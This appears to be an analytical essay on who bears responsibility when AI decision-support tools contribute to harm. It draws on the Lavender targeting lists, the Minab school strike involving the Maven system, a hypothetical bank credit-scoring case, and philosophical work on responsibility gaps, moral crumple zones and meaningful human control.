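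The sources said that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One of them described the human role as a "rubber stamp". In the excerpt in Longreads (2024), this officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks.

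Abraham's sources also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants even by the army's own definition. Checking that the target is male would catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his sister, but not if the target were a male civil defence worker whose calls resembled a militant's. In the earlier formula, c would be close to zero for mistakes about men.

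The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal definition.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. A database that scores or marks people becomes decision support when officers use its output as a reason to attack, whatever the army calls it. The two sides also disagree about what officers did. The army described what its rules required and the sources described how they worked, so both accounts could be accurate. Records of how long each officer had a file open would help settle this, but the army has not published any.

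If the sources are right, the officer with 20 seconds shared the decision with whoever approved the lists in advance. That person had already accepted that roughly one name in ten would be wrong, much as our bank's risk manager decided thousands of refusals by choosing a cutoff, and could reasonably count as someone who planned the attacks. The 10% rate does not show that Lavender was less accurate than the officers it helped, because nobody has published the officers' error rate without it. But even at the same error rate, a faster process produces more mistaken attacks per day.

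### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite images showing that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website.

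The Pentagon has investigated but apparently not published its findings. Lawmakers demanded them in July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The most detailed account therefore comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, whom Bloomberg interviewed for the investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

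They said that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into the Maven Smart System, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data to help staff find targets and plan attacks. It also uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications, according to Military Times.

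US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once spent hours preparing target lists, but much of that work now took minutes. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters in charge, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one.

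This account does not establish that AI chose to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's job, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Cooper and Petraeus are probably right, but the public still does not know who approved this target or what that person reviewed beforehand.

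In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti (2026) blamed the people who compiled the target list. The original mistake does seem to have been human. But Maven turned an old record into a current recommendation, and the pace it made possible left less time to question that record.

Having many reviewers helps little if they all use the same database. If five people check a target and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake, only about 3% of mistakes would get past all five. But if they only compare the recommendation with the same outdated database, all five will miss a mistake in the database. A legal justification drafted from that database would repeat the mistake, so a lawyer would need another source, such as a recent photograph, to find it.

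Palantir said that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government had primary responsibility for data quality, but that users of such tools often expect more than the contract promises. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. This sensible change suggests that the expectation was reasonable, even if the contract did not support it.

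### Was the strike a war crime?

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime at Minab. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission called the attack indiscriminate and concluded that the US had acted "recklessly", knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility.

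The mission also reported that the US had acted on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which Bloomberg's sources did not mention. Both accounts could be true, since such a report might explain why an old target became urgent. But they raise questions about different people: whoever maintained the database, if the classification was outdated, and whoever received the report about the commander that week, if it was false.

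Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made its case more convincing. Recklessness is hard to establish because it depends on what people knew. A planner who believed that Maven would flag outdated records did not knowingly risk using them. That belief might protect the planner from a criminal charge, but it counts against whoever trained the planner and let the belief spread.

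Past cases give little reason to expect prosecutions. After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 because of a misidentification, the Pentagon found no violation of the law and disciplined nobody. Human Rights Watch (2026) has called on the US to publish its findings on Minab and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. It also wants a rule against basing targeting decisions solely on AI-generated recommendations. That rule might not have stopped the Minab attack, because the recommendation matched the military's own database.

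### Could these tools protect civilians?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, but it has not called for a ban on decision support. It says these tools should support human judgment rather than replace it, and that users must be able to question the output and make the legal assessments themselves. It accepts that better information could help commanders spare civilians, but warns about poor data, automation bias and the pressure to decide faster.

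Minab is one of the better arguments for using more AI. Albergotti points out that software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school through an internet search. He reports that the military at the time used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and less for fixed sites already on its lists. Palantir's new function has already caught some anomalies, according to Bloomberg's source. Software that looks for reasons to remove a target could save lives, even if using AI to find more targets leads to more deaths.

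*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. It found increased civilian harm and no sign that the technology had reduced it. This does not establish that Maven caused the increase, because the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and has not disclosed which strikes used Maven.

Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account. If he is right, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat, and a test of how often Maven recognises vehicles would still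 have counted the detection as a success.

### Promises to keep humans involved

States have made several commitments on military AI, but few are precise. More than 50 have endorsed a US-led declaration from 2023, which is not legally binding. Under it, people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said so in a statement, and China's official summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

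The latest commitment is broader but less certain. On 20 November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks recorded this. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (Anews, 2026) quotes a joint declaration, but that declaration was about nuclear war, and Russia's president joined it too.

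Bessent described the agreement in two ways, first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A strike on one building might fall under the first description but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

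Even the stricter version would probably have allowed the attack on Minab, since people took part at every stage. It would also have allowed an officer to approve a name from Lavender's list after 20 seconds. A more useful promise would specify what the human has to check.

### What a commander has to know

States commonly define "feasible" precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, considering both humanitarian and military needs. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, not on what emerged later. They do not have to understand an algorithm's calculations, just as they do not have to understand a radar's signal processing. But a commander who relies on a tool to verify a target has to know what the tool verifies. Before approving a target, a commander could ask

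- when someone last confirmed what the site is, and from what evidence,
- which checks the software makes and which it leaves to staff,
- how often it has been wrong about similar targets in similar conditions,
- whether the estimate of civilian harm uses current information about who is there.

The most useful answer at Minab would have been the date the building's database entry was last confirmed. An overall accuracy figure would have helped much less. Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, which matters when it is picking out vehicles from a drone feed but is little help in judging whether a database entry is out of date.

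The law also allows for commanders who have only seconds to decide because their troops are under fire. But the US chose when to start its attack on Iran, and the school's building was a fixed target. If comparing recent images and searching the internet took 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one working day for 63 people. The Pentagon has thousands of analysts. It is therefore hard to argue that such checks were not feasible, unless a commander may treat a deadline set by their own government as a circumstance beyond anyone's control.

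Individual commanders cannot supply all of this information themselves, so they depend on others to test the software, train the staff and keep the database current. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has published draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because official doctrine does not yet provide them. Staffing also affects what is feasible. The cuts to Central Command's civilian harm team made careful review harder, but Article 57 may not apply to the person who made them, because a decision about staffing is not a decision to attack.

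## Can responsibility disappear between the person, the organisation and the model?

Suppose the credit bureau's model gives low scores to people who have recently changed their surname, because it cannot match them with their earlier borrowing. Nobody at the bureau or the bank has noticed. A reliable borrower marries, takes a new name and applies for a loan. The model gives a score of 540, and the loan officer refuses the application. The officer could not see the problem from the score, the risk manager had chosen the cutoff because of good test results, and the model's designers never thought about surnames. Some philosophers would say that nobody deserves blame for this refusal, and they call such cases responsibility gaps.

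### The argument for a gap

The argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing.
2. Someone who relies on an opaque model may lack both the control and the knowledge.
3. The model's designers did not foresee the error and could not reasonably have done so.
4. Nobody else involved had enough control and knowledge either.
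5. So nobody deserves blame.

In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that responsibility can disappear when machines keep learning while people use them. With an ordinary machine, he wrote, the instructions determine who is responsible. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. A machine that changes its own behaviour has no fixed instructions. Matthias imagined a lift system that learns an office building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had altered its settings since installation, and nobody in the building controlled it.

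Matthias considered operators, programmers and manufacturers. A bank also has managers who bought the model, set the cutoff and decided how often to test it. His argument applies to the bank only if those managers are not responsible either.

### Does it apply to software that only recommends?

The lift acts by itself, whereas a person sees a credit score and decides whether to refuse credit. Matthias discussed that arrangement only in a footnote, about software that looks for lung cancer cells. He called it "the trivial solution" to have a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejected it because the software was meant for places without experts, and added that nobody would need the machines if an expert were available for each one. He was wrong about the second point, because hospitals now routinely give AI to radiologists, who can find more cancers with it.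 Many of these models also stay fixed between updates, so a supplier can test the same version that doctors will use.

Matthias also argued that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do, which applies quite well to recommendations. A loan officer who sees only a score of "540" is in that position, and having the final say does not help the officer notice a problem with surnames.

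However, Matthias set the standard for knowledge too high. He thought that knowing a machine's failure rate was no use in assigning responsibility, because the rate does not guarantee that the machine will work on a particular occasion. But a surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in 200 cannot predict which patient will die, and is still responsible for recommending it. Similarly, the risk manager can be responsible for accepting a known rate of wrong refusals without foreseeing any particular one. The bureau could also have found the surname problem by comparing people's scores before and after they changed their names. If a careful company would have made that comparison, the bureau's designers are not blameless. The argument therefore works only for errors that reasonable testing would have missed.

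Decision support may create a different kind of gap. Zeiser argues in *Owning Decisions* (2024) that it can be hard to attribute the value judgments in a decision to anyone. Suppose the software shows the word "decline" instead of a score. Its design trades the cost of a bad loan against the harm of refusing a good borrower. If the bank never chose that trade-off and the supplier never thought about it, the refusal reflects a value judgment that nobody made. Zeiser thinks this is most obvious when software recommends an action, but that it can also happen when software only describes the facts. If the software shows only a score, the bank at least has to choose a cutoff, and the applicant can ask the risk manager to defend it.

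### The problem of many hands

Responsibility was hard to locate in large organisations long before they used machine learning. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He preferred to judge each official by what they caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly, and thought it was a mistake to blame whoever is in charge or the group as a whole instead.

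Suppose the bank needs two officers' approval to accept an applicant below the cutoff, and both refuse. Neither officer could have changed the outcome by approving alone. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a gap as a case where nobody is "counterfactually" responsible, roughly meaning that no one person could have prevented the outcome. The two-signature rule creates a gap by that definition, even without AI.

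Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the officers' excuse because if "someone else would have done it" excused one of them, it would excuse both, and nobody would be responsible for the refusal. He asks instead whether each person's act would have been necessary for the outcome if nobody else had done enough to cause it. If the second officer had approved the loan, the first officer's refusal would have been necessary to stop it, and vice versa, so both officers count as causes.

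*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a proof by Braham and van Hees about group decisions in which several people judge the options by several criteria. The proof shows that a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and the fragmentation of responsibility among members only if one person dictates the result. A bank could make one officer fully responsible by letting that officer decide alone, but it would lose the benefit of a second opinion.

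Ignorance also does not always excuse executives. Thompson argues that they are responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. An insurer that sets strict length-of-stay targets should expect staff to follow the software's estimate too closely, even if it cannot know which patient will be harmed.

But Thompson accepts that the individual faults may add up to much less than the harm. None of the staff mistakes in the officials' account of the Minab strike, for example, seems remotely as serious as the deaths at the school.

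### When the nearest person gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro, killing all 228 people. Ice crystals had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so it switched off, leaving the pilots in control without some of the aircraft's automatic protections against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose and made the aircraft stall. The right response was to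 lower the nose.

The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. One pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel the other's movements. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. If a pilot then lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the stall warning resumed, as if the correct move had caused the problem. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

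French investigators listed the crew's actions, the crew's training and the aircraft's feedback among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only late in its story that Airbus already knew about icing in these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a handover that goes badly can only count as the pilot's failure.

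The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, at least at first. She objects to how much of the blame they received. She chose a few famous accidents, so her article cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the operators largely escaped blame.

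Flight 447's autopilot flew the aircraft, so it was not decision support. But people who use decision support may be even more likely to be wrongly blamed, because their employer can truthfully say that a human made the final decision.

In a moral crumple zone, someone receives blame that mostly belongs to other people, whereas in a responsibility gap, nobody deserves blame. An organisation that confuses the two can make matters worse. It may try to close a gap by having an employee approve every recommendation, but if the employee cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, this only determines who will be blamed. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious danger of badly designed oversight, because it looks like human control but leaves the overseer unable to prevent harm.

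### Is the person responsible for relying on the model?

One reply to the gap argument is that people are responsible for choosing to rely on a model, even if they do not understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, compare this with tossing a coin to settle an important matter. You know the method is random, and you cannot blame the coin for the result.

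Van den Hoven earlier argued that pilots should check, before they fly, whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and then cannot override a faulty system is responsible for not having checked. But pilots depend on engineers and inspectors, who may be responsible if the pilot checked properly. Designers should make the check reasonably easy.

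This is a good reply when the user chose the software, like a doctor who buys a diagnostic program for their own practice. It is much weaker for our loan officer, who has to use the score or find another job. The officer could still be to blame if they noticed several strange refusals of newly married applicants and told nobody.

In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022), Kevin Baum and colleagues agree that closing a responsibility gap often takes a person who is directly responsible for each decision. They argue that this person also needs an explanation of the recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons. The surname case supports them, because if the screen had shown "no borrowing history before this year", the officer could have asked whether the applicant had used another name. But explanations often fail to help people spot wrong advice,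 so an officer with an explanation might look more responsible without being any better at catching errors. An explanation also isn't always necessary, since a doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug that works well in trials even if nobody knows how it works.

### Blaming the organisation

Others, notably the philosopher Peter French, hold the organisation responsible as a body. According to Thompson, supporters of this view argue that it avoids unfairly blaming individuals and that the organisation is usually best able to pay compensation and make reforms. People already talk about companies this way. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* gives the example of Volkswagen and Audi, which in 2018 admitted responsibility for failures of supervision in the diesel emissions scandal and paid large fines.

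Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be a moral agent, but Thompson points out that a court can fine one either way. He objects only when the organisation alone is blamed, because its members then all look equally guilty or equally innocent, and someone still has to carry out the reforms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a related worry, that blaming a group is unfair to members who did not cause the harm. If the bank pays a fine for the surname error, its shareholders bear the cost, while the manager who cancelled the model's annual review may get a bonus.

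### Accepting responsibility in advance

People can also agree to be responsible before anything goes wrong. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. Thompson makes a less drastic proposal for organisations in general, which is to appoint overseers to monitor how an organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If a structural fault later caused a disaster, it would be clear who should have dealt with it.

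Thompson's version is fairer because the overseer promises to do something possible. Nobody can prevent every wrong refusal, but a manager can compare refusal rates for different groups each month. A manager who accepts that job but never looks at the figures has broken a promise, which is a fault that might not otherwise exist. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these aims conflict, since overseers often learn most from friends inside the organisation.

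A person who volunteers to take the blame for whatever the software does is still a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for behaviour they cannot control.

### Answering without being to blame

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that new technology creates no responsibility gap, because blame is only one way we hold people responsible. Responsibility can also include the duty to answer for a harm and repair it. Even if nobody deserves blame for the surname refusal, the bank can explain what happened, reconsider the application and look for other people with the same problem.

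This reply limits what follows from the argument for a gap in blame, but it does not refute the argument, because it does not prove that somebody deserves blame. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together and warned that the gap threatened the foundations of liability. A legislature can avoid much of that threat by making a supplier pay for defects without proof of fault, as the EU's new product liability rules do.

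The duty to answer can also fail in practice. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, write that when AI agents fail, the failure is "everyone’s and no one’s". They describe a mainly institutional vacuum, in which AI acts faster than people can intervene and laws have not caught up. They also insist that every "decision" by an AI system comes from permissions, training and uses that people chose. If they are right, there are usually people who could answer for a failure, but nobody has made them do so. Making them answer should be easier when software only recommends than when an agent acts, because there is time to record who relied on the recommendation and why.

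### Could some gaps be acceptable?

People already accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician, and society bears the cost. John Danaher went further in 2022, arguing that some gaps in responsibility may be welcome. In his view, some choices are tragic whichever option a person takes, and leaving them to a machine can spare people that burden.

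Danaher's argument is less useful for decision support, because the person has to choose. A doctor who follows a recommendation about which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed may feel some relief, but has still made the choice.

A responsibility gap is easier to accept when society shares the loss, as it does with a lost Mars vehicle. If the bank keeps the savings from automated scoring while the newly married applicant loses a house, it seems unfair to call the refusal an accident and do nothing more. The bank should also have to investigate before it concludes that nobody was at fault, because an organisation that never tested its software could use the same claim as an excuse.

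### Meaningful human control at the bank

Campaigners against autonomous weapons made "meaningful human control" a popular demand in the 2010s, but few people could say exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it by setting out two necessary conditions, which they based on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, the credit model seems to detect unreliable borrowers, but sometimes it detects new surnames. The system here includes people as well as software, so an officer may restore tracking by asking about a former name and overriding the score, but not if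 the software blocks every approval below 580.

Their tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world,
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to several people, and require one person to meet both parts of the condition. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both parts, so they think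 there is arguably a responsibility gap.

The bank could easily end up in the same position:

| Person | Understands the score's limits? | Accepts that refusals are partly theirs? |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau's designer | Yes | No, because the bank decides |
| Risk manager | Yes, from the test results | No, because officers are supposed to catch exceptions |
| Loan officer | No, and assumes that the score covers everything relevant | Yes, because the officer signs the letter |

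Everyone in this table is acting sensibly, but nobody has both kinds of understanding. The bank could fix this by teaching the officer which applicants the model scores badly and letting the officer approve them. It could also tell the risk manager in writing that the manager is responsible for refusals below the cutoff. If the software blocks all exceptions, only the second solution is fair, because even a well-informed officer could not change the result.

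Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to apply the tracing condition more strictly than they word it. As worded, it is enough for someone to be "in a position to" understand. Our risk manager could surely work out that applicants may blame whoever chose the cutoff, so the manager already satisfies the condition and there is no gap. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not count the programmers in the weapons example, who could presumably work out the same thing. They seem to want people who actually feel responsible, because such people are more likely to prevent harm. That is a sensible aim for training and job design, but it is a poor test of blame because the risk manager could escape blame by never thinking about the applicants.

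### Experiments on blame

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel less responsible when an AI limits their choices. They recruited 280 people online and analysed answers from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. After each video, six actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Participants were told that an AI had greyed out unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

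Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and knew less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The results for the AI are less clear. In their summary, Faas and colleagues report no change, but in their detailed results they report a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

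In the first nine videos, people with one option made the best decisions because the AI had left them only the correct action. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. The AI therefore improved decisions in this experiment only when it left people no real choice, which was also when they felt less responsible. Professionals might react differently, since the participants were not drone experts and no real drone crashed.

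The study measured how responsible people felt, not how much others blamed them. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how outsiders assign blame, using stories about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This fits Elish's theory, though the machine was driving, not advising.

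The mock jurors in the first chemotherapy study, by contrast, were more lenient towards doctors who followed the software's advice, so following a model's advice can protect a person from blame as well as expose them to it. But those jurors were judging only the doctor, and they might have assigned blame differently if they could also have blamed the software's supplier.

These experiments can't show who deserves blame. In the last drone video, participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one, even though nobody could have prevented the crash. If blame depended on how responsible people felt, a bank could make its officers blameworthy by adding a useless button to their screens.

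When Faas and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", those who agreed may have meant only that the system caused the crash. People say that a storm was responsible for a crash without thinking that the storm deserves punishment. The answers may therefore not support the paper's conclusion that people treated the AI as a moral agent, which most philosophers think it is not.
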